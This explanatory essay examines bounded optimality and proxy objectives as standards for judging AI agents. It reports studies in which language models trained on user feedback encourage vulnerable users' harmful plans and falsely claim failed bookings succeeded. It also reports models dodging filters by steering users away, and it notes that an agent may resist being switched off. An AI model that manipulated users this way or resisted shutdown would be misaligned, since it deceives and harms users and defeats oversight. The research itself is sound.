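# Bounded optimality as a standard for judging whether an AI agent serves people

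## What bounded optimality is and what it compares an agent with

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging artificial agents, meaning systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on it. An agent meets the standard if no other program that its machine can run would score higher in the same situations. The standard therefore compares the agent with other programs that have the same limits on speed and memory. The term dates from the 1980s, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, formally defined it.

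The definition of bounded optimality ranks programs only after someone has chosen how to score them. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent is good for the people it acts for (its users) therefore has to choose a score, decide which people and situations count, and specify the machine that the competing programs must run on. Most of the difficulty lies in these choices, which are hard to state clearly without the exact definition.

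### The trouble with ideal action

The classical standard in economics and philosophy is perfect rationality. At every instant, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived so far. Utility is a number for how good a course of events is, and expected utility is the average of that number over the possible courses, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent can still have poor information and turn out wrong, but it has to choose instantly, and every real agent takes time to choose. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

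Theorists still work with agents of this kind. AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that this ideal policy does not account for the agent's own computation.

Russell and Subramanian compare perfect rationality with three other notions. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started to think. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, taking into account the time that thinking takes. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its machine.

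Metalevel rationality, which I. J. Good described in 1971 under the name "type II" rationality, is not a sufficient repair, because picking the best computation takes computation too. To be metalevel rational, a chess program with a time limit for each move would have to run whichever sequence of lookahead steps selects the best move, out of all the sequences that finish in time. Finding that sequence may well be harder than finding a move. So metalevel rationality, like perfect rationality, can require something that no program does.

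Russell and Subramanian optimise an agent's program rather than its individual actions or trains of thought. Designers produce only the program, which generates both in every situation that comes up during the agent's life, so it makes sense to score the program over all those situations. A best program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many. For example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, playing chess under tournament rules, can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters. The standard is therefore attainable by definition, even when, as here, nobody knows which program attains it.

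A bounded-optimal program can take bad actions. It may answer hastily in a hard case because the deadline leaves no time for anything better, or because a program that handled this case well would do worse in more common ones. Anybody judging an agent on its users' behalf therefore cannot tell from one answer, good or bad, whether its program is bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian see a parallel in moral philosophy, where attention moved from the consequences of single acts to the consequences of general rules for acting, though they add that philosophers had reasons other than limits on computation.

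### The definition

The machine, $M$, is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, meaning what the agent perceives at that moment. It then executes a finite number of instructions and outputs a new internal state and an action. If the program has not finished computing, the action may be null, in which case the agent does nothing while its environment continues to change.

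The agent program, $l$, is the code that turns percepts into actions. For a trained model, the program is the weights (the numbers learned in training) plus the software around them. The machine is the hardware and interpreter that run the program.

A program running on a machine $M$ produces a behaviour, which is a rule that maps everything perceived so far to the next action. Russell and Subramanian call this rule an agent function. It is feasible on $M$ if some program on $M$ produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must return the right output at the right moment, not just eventually. For example, a chess program could search to the end of the game and then return the perfect move. Under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose, so it does not behave as the perfect player would.

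An environment, $E$, consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the present one and the agent's action, and a rule for what the agent perceives of each state. Designers seldom know which environment their agent will face, so they work with a set of environments, $\mathbf{E}$, and a probability $p(E)$ for each. When the environments are people with requests, these probabilities form the case mix, which is how likely the agent is to meet each kind of person and situation.

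The utility function, $U$, assigns a number to each complete course of events. The value of a program is then its average score,

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{the events that follow when } l \text{ runs on } M \text{ in } E),$$

and the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that machine $M$ can run, and "argmax" selects the program in that set with the largest value. That is the program with the highest average score when each program is run in every environment, the results are scored with $U$, and the scores are weighted by probability. If several programs tie, any of them qualifies. The formula for perfect rationality has the same form, but it maximizes over all agent functions, feasible or not, so the machine does not appear in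 it. Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the machine belongs in the formula for bounded optimality because it can do only so much computation before the world changes.

Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment. In their words, it "defines the problem to be solved by the designer of the agent". Some programs represent it explicitly, but many do not need to. An agent can therefore be bounded-optimal for a utility function that appears nowhere in its code, and a program that often refers to the user's welfare can still score badly on any reasonable measure of that welfare.

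"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" works through a simulated mail sorter, which shows how much the optimal program depends on the designer's numbers. The machine reads the zip code on each letter and routes the letter to a bin. A letter scores 1 in the correct bin, 0 in the wrong bin, and a value chosen by the designer if the machine rejects it. The method that builds the optimal program leaves out every reading procedure whose accuracy is below the score for a rejected letter. If that score is high enough, the best program rejects all the mail without reading any. The proof of optimality still holds, regardless of what the people waiting for their letters think of the result.

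### Three procedures and a deadline

A smaller example from the same work shows the definition in operation. The agent's programs are sequences of ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure has a quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends if the agent takes that action at once, and a running time in seconds. There are three:

- $r_1$ = (0.2, 2)
- $r_2$ = (0.5, 5)
- $r_3$ = (0.7, 7)

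The machine runs the procedures in the order the program gives. When the deadline arrives, it takes the action that the best completed procedure recommends. Russell and Subramanian prove in Theorem 1 that when the deadline is fixed and known, the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time is by itself a bounded-optimal program.

| Deadline | Procedures that can finish | Best program | Value |
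|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | $r_1$ | $r_1$ | 0.2 |
| 6 seconds | $r_1$, $r_2$ | $r_2$ | 0.5 |
| 8 seconds | $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ | $r_3$ | 0.7 |

The theorem holds because only the best completed procedure counts, so running a weaker one first only uses up time. With 8 seconds available, $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ takes 7 seconds and earns 0.5. Running $r_1$ before $r_3$ is worse because the pair needs 9 seconds, so $r_3$ never finishes and the agent earns only the 0.2 from $r_1$.

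With a 4-second deadline, the program $r_1$ is bounded-optimal even though its decisions are poor, but with an 8-second deadline it is far from optimal. On a machine twice as fast, $r_3$ finishes in 3.5 seconds, so $r_1$ is no longer the best choice even for the 4-second deadline. A claim that an agent is bounded-optimal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the machine, the environments and the utility function.

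The probabilities matter as much as the time limit. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent gets a signal when it arrives. The program $r_3$, which was the best program for a known deadline of 8 seconds, now finishes in only 30% of cases and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The sequence $r_1 r_2$ is worth more. In 50% of cases the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when the agent has the 0.2 answer ready, and in 30% it falls later, when the agent has the 0.5 answer. Its value is therefore 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, the highest any sequence reaches, though $r_2$ alone ties with it. In the mail-sorter simulation, where letters also arrive at unpredictable times, the best sequence of reading networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at roughly six letters a minute, solely because of how the program was arranged and with no extra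 computing power.

### Horvitz's earlier definition

The term is older than the 1995 definition. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), listed bounded optimality among the properties he wanted from a reasoning system with limited resources. He wanted the system to choose the available inference strategy, or sequence of strategies, with the greatest "comprehensive value" for the problem, meaning the net expected utility of running it. This is the value of the better information after accounting for delay and other drawbacks.

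Horvitz's example is an intensive-care patient whose breathing trouble is getting worse. An automated system must estimate the probability of some condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It can use repeated random simulation, which is more precise in the long run, or a simplified model of the case, which improves faster at first. While delay is moderately harmful, simulation has the higher peak value. If the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes much more harmful, and the simplified model becomes the better choice. A physician specifies the harm of delay in advance, so here too the standard of value comes from outside the program.

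Horvitz's definition selects among strategies that the system already has, for a given problem and a given amount of resources, while Russell and Subramanian's selects among all programs the machine can run, for a whole distribution of environments. Horvitz later adopted a wording much closer to theirs. His web page *Bounded optimality* describes the goal in terms of a system's expected utility given its hardware and the challenges it will meet, perhaps over its lifetime. The page credits his 1987 paper with introducing that goal, but the definition printed in the paper is narrower. It also contrasts the goal with the heuristic approaches of Herbert Simon, the economist who originated the general idea of bounded rationality, whose "satisficing" agents stop at the first option that is good enough.

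Russell argued again for bounded optimality in 1997 and 2016, as a candidate definition of intelligence for the field of artificial intelligence. The 1995 version is more useful for judging whether an agent serves its users, because it lists everything a judge has to specify and includes in the comparison every program the provider could have run instead.

### Splitting the gap between an ideal agent and a real one

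Russell and Subramanian need only one utility function, but someone judging an agent on its users' behalf needs two, because the provider, the company that builds or runs the agent, seldom optimises the users' good directly. It builds or trains the agent to maximise a stated objective, such as user ratings, and the best program for that objective may not be the best one for the users.

Let $U$ now be a utility function that scores events by how good they are for the users, and let $V$ be the expected value that goes with it, for one machine and one case mix throughout. Four agents enter the comparison:

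- $f_{\text{ideal}}$, the perfectly rational agent for $U$, with no limit on its computation;
- $l_{\text{users}}$, the best program for $U$ that the machine can run;
- $l_{\text{stated}}$, the best program for the stated objective that the same machine can run;
- $l_{\text{actual}}$, the program the users in fact get.

The resource shortfall is what users lose because no program on the machine matches the ideal agent: $V(f_{\text{ideal}}) - V(l_{\text{users}})$. The objective shortfall is what they lose when the best program for the stated objective replaces the best program for them: $V(l_{\text{users}}) - V(l_{\text{stated}})$. The program shortfall is the value to users of the best program for the stated objective, minus that of the actual agent: $V(l_{\text{stated}}) - V(l_{\text{actual}})$. Add the three and the middle terms cancel:

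$$V(f_{\text{ideal}}) - V(l_{\text{actual}}) = \text{resource shortfall} + \text{objective shortfall} + \text{program shortfall}.$$

All three are amounts of value to users, including the last, even though the stated objective determines one of the two programs it compares. If several programs tie for first place on the stated objective, the judge must choose one and use it in both the objective shortfall and the program shortfall. The choice moves value between these two shortfalls but doesn't change their sum.

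This split is specific to this reference and is not part of the 1995 theory. It separates losses that need different remedies. A faster machine can shrink the resource shortfall, but only changing the objective can remove the objective shortfall.

The resource shortfall cannot be negative, because the ideal agent is the best of all agent functions and every program on the machine produces an agent function. In the three-procedure example with a deadline of 4 seconds, the shortfall is at least 0.5, because the best program earns 0.2 and an agent that could take $r_3$'s recommended action at once would earn 0.7. The objective shortfall cannot be negative either, because $l_{\text{users}}$ does at least as well for users as any other program on the machine, including $l_{\text{stated}}$.

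The program shortfall has no such guarantee. By definition, $l_{\text{stated}}$ scores at least as high as the actual program on the stated objective, but it may score lower on $U$. Suppose a provider trains an advice agent on user ratings, and the program with the best possible ratings gets them partly by flattery. The agent that the training actually produces gets lower ratings, but it flatters less and gives sound advice more often. Its program shortfall is then negative, and further training towards higher ratings could bring it closer to bounded optimality for the stated objective while leaving its users worse off.

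## Choosing the objective: what the best program guarantees users, and when it harms them

A judge has to choose the utility function first, because it determines what bounded optimality is worth to users. If the function scores events by how good they are for users, then on average users do no worse with a bounded-optimal program than with one that does nothing or one that hands every case to a person. This modest guarantee holds if the assumed mix of cases is right and the machine can run the program being compared.

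### The do-nothing guarantee

Let $l_0$ be the program that does nothing or hands over, and let $V$ again be the expected value to users. The proof takes two lines:

1. The machine can run $l_0$, so $l_0$ belongs to the set $\mathcal{L}_M$.
2. No program in that set has a higher value than $l_{\text{users}}$, so $V(l_{\text{users}}) \geq V(l_0)$.

The proof requires only that a program score at least as well as $l_0$ on the users' utility, a much weaker condition than bounded optimality. A provider could therefore get the same guarantee by comparing a single candidate with $l_0$ and running the better of the two.

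Each condition excludes a good deal:

- The utility must be the users' own. An agent that maximises ratings, viewing time or revenue falls outside the guarantee, even if it is bounded-optimal for that objective.
- The case mix must be right. Suppose a machine cannot tell routine questions from hard ones in time. Answering a routine question is worth 1 to the user, answering a hard one costs the user 5, and handing over is worth 0. If a tenth of the questions are hard, answering everything is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the best program answers. If a fifth turn out to be hard, the same program is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and users would do better with a handover.
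- The machine must be able to run $l_0$. This excludes agents that have to act whatever happens, and handovers when no person is available.

Even when the machine can run $l_0$, the guarantee may be weak. In the mail sorter that Russell and Subramanian describe, a letter causes a jam if the machine neither routes nor rejects it before the next one arrives. Doing nothing therefore works very badly, and an agent can do better than that and still perform poorly.

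The comparison also assumes that the agent is already installed. If a clinic has dismissed its receptionists, the do-nothing program leaves callers with an unanswered phone, but before the agent came they could speak to a person. Finding out whether users are better off than before requires comparing the agent with the old service. And since the guarantee is about an average, some users can lose while others gain more.

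### What survives when the objective is different

Now suppose the provider builds the agent for a stated objective, such as ratings, and let $V_S$ be a program's expected score on that objective. The same two-line proof gives $V_S(l_{\text{stated}}) \geq V_S(l_0)$, so the agent's expected ratings are at least as good as a silent agent's. This does not guarantee anything about users' own good unless ratings closely match it.

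It is possible to say how close they need to be. Put both scores on the same scale, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any course of events. Then

$$V(l_{\text{stated}}) \geq V_S(l_{\text{stated}}) - \varepsilon \geq V_S(l_0) - \varepsilon \geq V(l_0) - 2\varepsilon.$$

Users are then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with the do-nothing program. A small error in the objective does little harm as long as it is small everywhere, including in situations nobody has yet seen. The inequalities actually require the error to be small only for the events that $l_{\text{stated}}$ and $l_0$ bring about, but a provider rarely knows those events in advance.

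Providers usually know less than this. They may know that the objective covers what users value most, or that it matches what users want in nearly all the cases the providers tested, but neither is enough to guarantee that the best program for that objective will serve users.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit some of what people value. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people would like more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The stated objective, called the proxy, counts only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

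Theorem 1 proves that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

An omitted attribute at its minimum may not matter much, so Theorem 2 adds a condition under which the result is bad. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a move far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or brings utility below $u$. The condition holds exactly when, for any level $u$ and any objective that omits an attribute, optimisation by any method eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided an omitted attribute can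 fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the stated objective counts only those two. In the paper's plot, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

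In an illustrative case, no attribute can go below 0, and the system starts with revenue 2, engagement 4, diversity 6 and well-being 6, for a total utility of 18. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing the stated objective raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each but reduces the other two to 0, so the total falls to about 14.1. These totals measure the designers' utility, which includes their revenue. A judge acting for the users would leave revenue out, and the users' total falls from 16 to about 7.1.

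The robot in this model has unlimited computation and always eventually reaches the best state for its objective. The best program on a real machine may get only part of the way. The theorems therefore show where continued optimisation leads, but not how fast or how far a particular agent goes.

### When optimising is worse than doing nothing

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the compactness condition does not identify which cases are harmful. His example has two valuable features, $x$ and $y$, say happiness and beauty. Utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. The stated objective counts only $x$, so optimisation ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). The condition in Theorem 2 holds in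 both cases, so it is too weak to settle whether people end up worse off, which also requires that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth also finds the condition too strong, since it fails for every utility function with a lower bound. Compressing the same utility into the range between 0 and 1, while keeping the order of the states, breaks the condition. But the robot still drives the world into the same corner, and people starting from (3, 3) still end up worse off.

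He proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that if optimisation settles, it leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The starting point (3, 3) satisfies the condition, but (2, 2) does not.

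In this model the world stays as it is if the robot does nothing, so Actual Balance describes when optimising the wrong objective is worse than the do-nothing program. A judge can also use it to ask whether users now have something that the stated objective ignores and whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. People can often answer this without a full utility function. Neth's example is the significance of the papers in a university department that maximises its number of publications.

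Neth's paper uses two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss compares the final state with the best feasible one. It resembles the objective shortfall but ignores the machine's limits. Actual proxy loss compares the final state with the starting state. In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 from either starting point, while the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). An agent can therefore have a large objective shortfall and still leave people better off than they were.

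### Objectives that are almost right

Both of these analyses concern objectives that ignore something altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) instead examines objectives that pass a strict test of agreement with human values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a function $f$ gives the human value of each state of the world, and a function $g$, which serves as the stated objective, gives the value the trained agent assigns to it. An optimiser with power $k$ shifts probability towards states that $g$ rates highly, and as $k$ grows without limit it puts nearly all the probability on the top-rated ones. Cross and colleagues call $g$ catastrophic if the expected human value then falls to its lowest possible level for every optimiser and for all starting probabilities that give each state some chance.

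In their simplest setting there are finitely many states, and training guarantees that $f$ and $g$ disagree on at most a share $\beta$ of them. Theorem 4.1 covers the case in which people rate no state as perfect, that is, at exactly 1, and do not rate all states the same. A catastrophic $g$ can then pass the test if and only if

$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. One error is enough: copy $f$ everywhere, but give the worst state a value of 1. If $\beta$ is any smaller, the test allows no errors at all, and only $f$ itself passes.

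People may also regard some states as perfect. Theorem 4.2 states that if $f$ takes at least three different values, a catastrophic $g$ can pass if and only if

$$\beta \geq \frac{|X_{f=1}| + 1}{|X|},$$

where $|X_{f=1}|$ is the number of perfect states. The agent now has to misjudge every perfect state, because otherwise an optimiser might settle on one of them, and it has to overrate the worst state as well. With a million states, 1,000 of them perfect, a catastrophic $g$ needs 1,001 errors, an error rate of about 0.1%. People who would be fully content with many different outcomes are thus somewhat better protected than people who would be fully content with none. Below the threshold, optimisation can still lower human value, though not to the minimum under every optimiser.

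In a continuous world, $g$ passes the test if, for states drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that $f$ and $g$ differ by more than $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic $g$ can pass however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. The proof constructs $g$ by slightly adjusting $f$ and adding a narrow spike at the state that people like least. The spike can be thin enough that the test almost never samples it, but its tip is the highest point of $g$, so optimising $g$ leads to that state.

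Cross and colleagues also return to the attribute model and let the agent value everything that people value, but trade these things off at different rates. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. An objective can increase with both and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Their Theorem 6.1 generalizes this to worlds with bounded attributes. It concerns the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value at least one of these states at some low level $\eta$ or less, then some objective counts every attribute and still leads to an expected human value of at most $\eta$. A provider who adds every missing item to the objective therefore removes one source of harm but still has to get the weights right.

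These proofs show that harmful objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the function with the spike unnatural and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to serve people well. The proofs still matter for interpreting tests, because the harm depends on whether an objective is wrong in the cases that optimisation selects, and agreement on sampled cases measures only how often it is wrong. A judge therefore learns more from examining what the optimised agent does than from checking its objective on random cases.

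### The railway junction

A small example from Cross and colleagues shows how the harm grows with optimising power. Two trains approach a junction, and the agent controls two switches. People prefer that both trains go straight. If only one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values match people's except for the crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
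| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two columns differ in one state out of four, so the agent passes any test with $\beta$ of at least 1/4. Among the optimisers in the paper is the Boltzmann optimiser. If all four states are equally likely at the start, it gives state $x$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y e^{k g(y)}}.$$

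At power 1, the four weights are $e^{0.9}$, $e^{0.7}$, $e^{0.4}$ and $e^{1}$, or about 2.46, 2.01, 1.49 and 2.72, which add up to 8.68. The probability of a crash is 2.72 / 8.68 = 0.31. The expected human value is (0.9 × 2.46 + 0.7 × 2.01 + 0.4 × 1.49) / 8.68, or about 0.49. The calculation is the same for other powers. The last column gives the result when the optimiser uses the human values.

| Power | Probability of a crash | Expected score on the agent's values | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had human values |
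|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Without limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Someone who saw only the agent's own score would see steady improvement. Human value falls from the beginning, without the early period of benefit in the recommender example. The loss is also easy to miss at first, because it is only about 0.01 at power 1.

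One of the three shortfalls that make up an agent's total loss is negative here. The best program for people sets both switches straight and earns 0.9, which is also the ideal, so the resource shortfall is 0. The best program for the agent's values causes the crash and earns 0, so the objective shortfall is 0.9. An actual agent that behaves like the optimiser at power 10 earns 0.26, so its program shortfall is −0.26. Its total loss is 0.64, and would rise to 0.9 if the agent became bounded-optimal for its own values.

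### Whether a small machine protects users

An agent with few resources may still be unsafe under a bad objective. The loss is small at low optimising power, but a small machine does not imply low power. Power measures how strongly outcomes concentrate on what the objective rates highest, while the machine only limits which programs can run. Bounded optimality implies a complete search among those programs, however few there are.

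At the junction, the program that always makes both trains turn needs almost no memory or time. Any machine that can move the switches can run it, and no program is better by the agent's values. The bounded-optimal agent on the smallest such machine therefore crashes the trains every time, just as an agent with unlimited computing power would. A mail sorter that rejects every letter unread also needs less computation than one that sorts them. A provider can also search for a program on a large computer and then run it on a small one, so the size of the machine running a program doesn't show how much computation went into finding it.

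When a provider replaces a machine with a larger one that can do everything the old one did, the best achievable score on the stated objective cannot fall, and neither can the most value that any program could give users. But the program that scores highest on the objective may serve users better or worse than before. It serves them better if sound advice gets higher ratings than flattery but takes more computation than the old machine could provide. A smaller machine protects users only when the highest-scoring program on the larger one uses a form of manipulation that the smaller one could not run.

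An incomplete search can also protect users, as the lower powers in the railway table show, but the resulting agent may fall short of bounded optimality for its objective. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation on purpose, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of actions instead of taking the single best.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Experiments with language models show which way optimisation pushes, although nobody has shown that any of these models is bounded-optimal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to get approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and gave a thumbs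 up or thumbs down, and the researchers then trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

The conversations were one or two exchanges long and started from 128,000 different prompts, in four settings where the researchers expected trouble:

- In therapy-like talks, users described a wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The trained model encouraged them.
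- In booking requests, the booking tool failed, and users could not see that it had. The trained model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The trained model left out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
- In political questions, the trained model agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

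These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, bad behaviour could earn high ratings from every simulated user. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model identified them and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating nearly everyone else properly. The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

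Such targeting can raise the approval rate. Suppose sound advice always wins approval from the 98% and never from the 2%, and encouragement does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice then earns 98% approval, and encouraging everyone earns 2%. A program that can tell the groups apart earns 100%, so it is the best program for the stated objective on any machine that can run it. If the machine is too small to read the cues, the best program gives everyone sound advice, and the machine's limit protects the vulnerable users. The limit would not protect anyone in the booking setting, because no user can see that the tool failed, and a false confirmation takes no more computation than a true report.

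Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, which is harder to detect. The filter had in effect changed the objective, and training produced the behaviour that scored best under the new one.

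Ordinary tests missed much of this harmful behaviour. Scores on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often hardly changed after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not change at all. In the therapy setting, adding safety data improved the scores without reducing the harm. As in the continuous case of Cross and colleagues' theory, the bad behaviour occupies a small region that general tests rarely sample, and optimisation leads straight to it.

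The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their objectives. Williams and colleagues let one model, trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable, write out its reasoning before it answered. The text almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how the model produces its answers, but a judge cannot treat concern for users in an agent's reasoning as evidence that its objective matches theirs.

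The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. They chose the settings because they expected problems, so the results do not show how common such behaviour is in products. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their trials with conversations of up to ten steps were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. For evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. That study covers milder harms and involves paid raters rather than ordinary users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it has less to exploit than it would with a user whose history it can access.

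### Freezing, stopping or revising the objective

If the users' utility is too complex to write down, a provider can still change how the agent pursues the stated objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that keeps every attribute omitted from the objective unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

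The alternative is for a person to step in at regular intervals and either replace the objective or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the robot could destroy a large amount of something the objective omits, in return for a tiny gain in something it includes, before the person reacts. Switching the robot off immediately therefore has the best worst case, and it gives people exactly what the do-nothing program gives them.

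To do better, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to raise the ones the objective counts. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. If the objective counts the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, then small improvements in the objective also improve utility (Theorem 3).

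In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s$ is $1/(2s)$. At the starting values this is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement, and about 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so the designers picked the right pair at first. Once revenue and engagement are above 5 and the other two are below it, diversity and well-being become the more sensitive pair, and further optimisation of the same objective reduces the total. A person can avoid this fall by updating the objective often enough, as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the robot also keeps everything the current objective omits unchanged, these updates lead to the best state, under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit.

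Neth objects that people use a simplified objective because they lack the information this method needs. To find the most sensitive attributes, a person has to measure every attribute and its effect on utility. He suggests a less demanding rule: optimise the best available objective, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. This does not guarantee improvement, but it only requires people to know whether they are getting better or worse off. Even that can be hard to know, because the harm may come late or have another cause. In the booking experiment, a user whom the model had talked out of a trip might never notice a loss. The rule also works only if people can switch the agent off, and Neth warns that the agent may not let them.

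## Judging an agent that must learn what its users want

A provider can correct a bad objective only if the agent allows it. An agent that maximises a fixed score usually gains nothing more once it is switched off, so the best program for that score may be one that keeps people away from the switch. Stuart Russell's later work proposes an agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls it a mistake to give machines fixed objectives that may well diverge from people's own. He wants machines to pursue their users' objectives and to learn about them from what people do, including their choices, requests, commands and inaction. By this standard, a machine is good if its actions are likely to achieve what its users want, even though nobody has written that down.

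### Unknown preferences in the 1995 definition

Russell has argued for both this standard and bounded optimality, but separately. In his interview *Defining Intelligence*, he offers bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence and, at another point, warns about very competent machines with badly chosen objectives. *If We Succeed* does not mention bounded optimality. Neither do his slides *AI: The Story So Far*, which contain an early version of the proposal and list "computationally limited" among the traits that make people's values hard to learn.

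The two ideas are easy to combine. Let $\theta$ stand for what a particular user wants, and let the utility of a course of events depend on it. The case mix now has to say how likely each combination of situation and preferences is:

$$V(l, M) = \sum_{E,\,\theta} p(E, \theta)\; U(\text{the events that follow when } l \text{ runs on } M \text{ in } E;\ \theta).$$

The environment $E$ includes the user's behaviour. The program never receives $\theta$ as an input and can only infer it from what the user says and does. The rest of the definition, including the comparison with every other program the machine can run, is unchanged. The 1995 definition already covers this case, because $\theta$ can be a hidden part of the environment's state.

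Russell points out that an agent that can learn nothing more about its users' preferences may as well maximise the average of the possible objectives. Once it can get further evidence, that shortcut fails, and programs that ask, watch or wait may do better than any program that maximises the average.

Scoring the agent by its users' own utility removes the objective shortfall in principle. But the provider still has to assume how common each set of preferences is and how people with those preferences behave. If those assumptions are wrong, the provider has again built the best program for something other than its users' good.

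### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of this situation with two players, a user and an assistant. It works as follows:

1. Chance selects a starting state and the preferences $\theta$. Only the user sees $\theta$.
2. At each step the user and the assistant both act, and the state changes.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and $\theta$.
4. The assistant chooses its next action from the history of states and actions alone.

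Both players want the highest expected total reward, which depends on what the user really wants and not on a rating. Misleading the user therefore does not in itself help the assistant. The assistant has a reason to find out what the user wants, and the user has a reason to teach the assistant.

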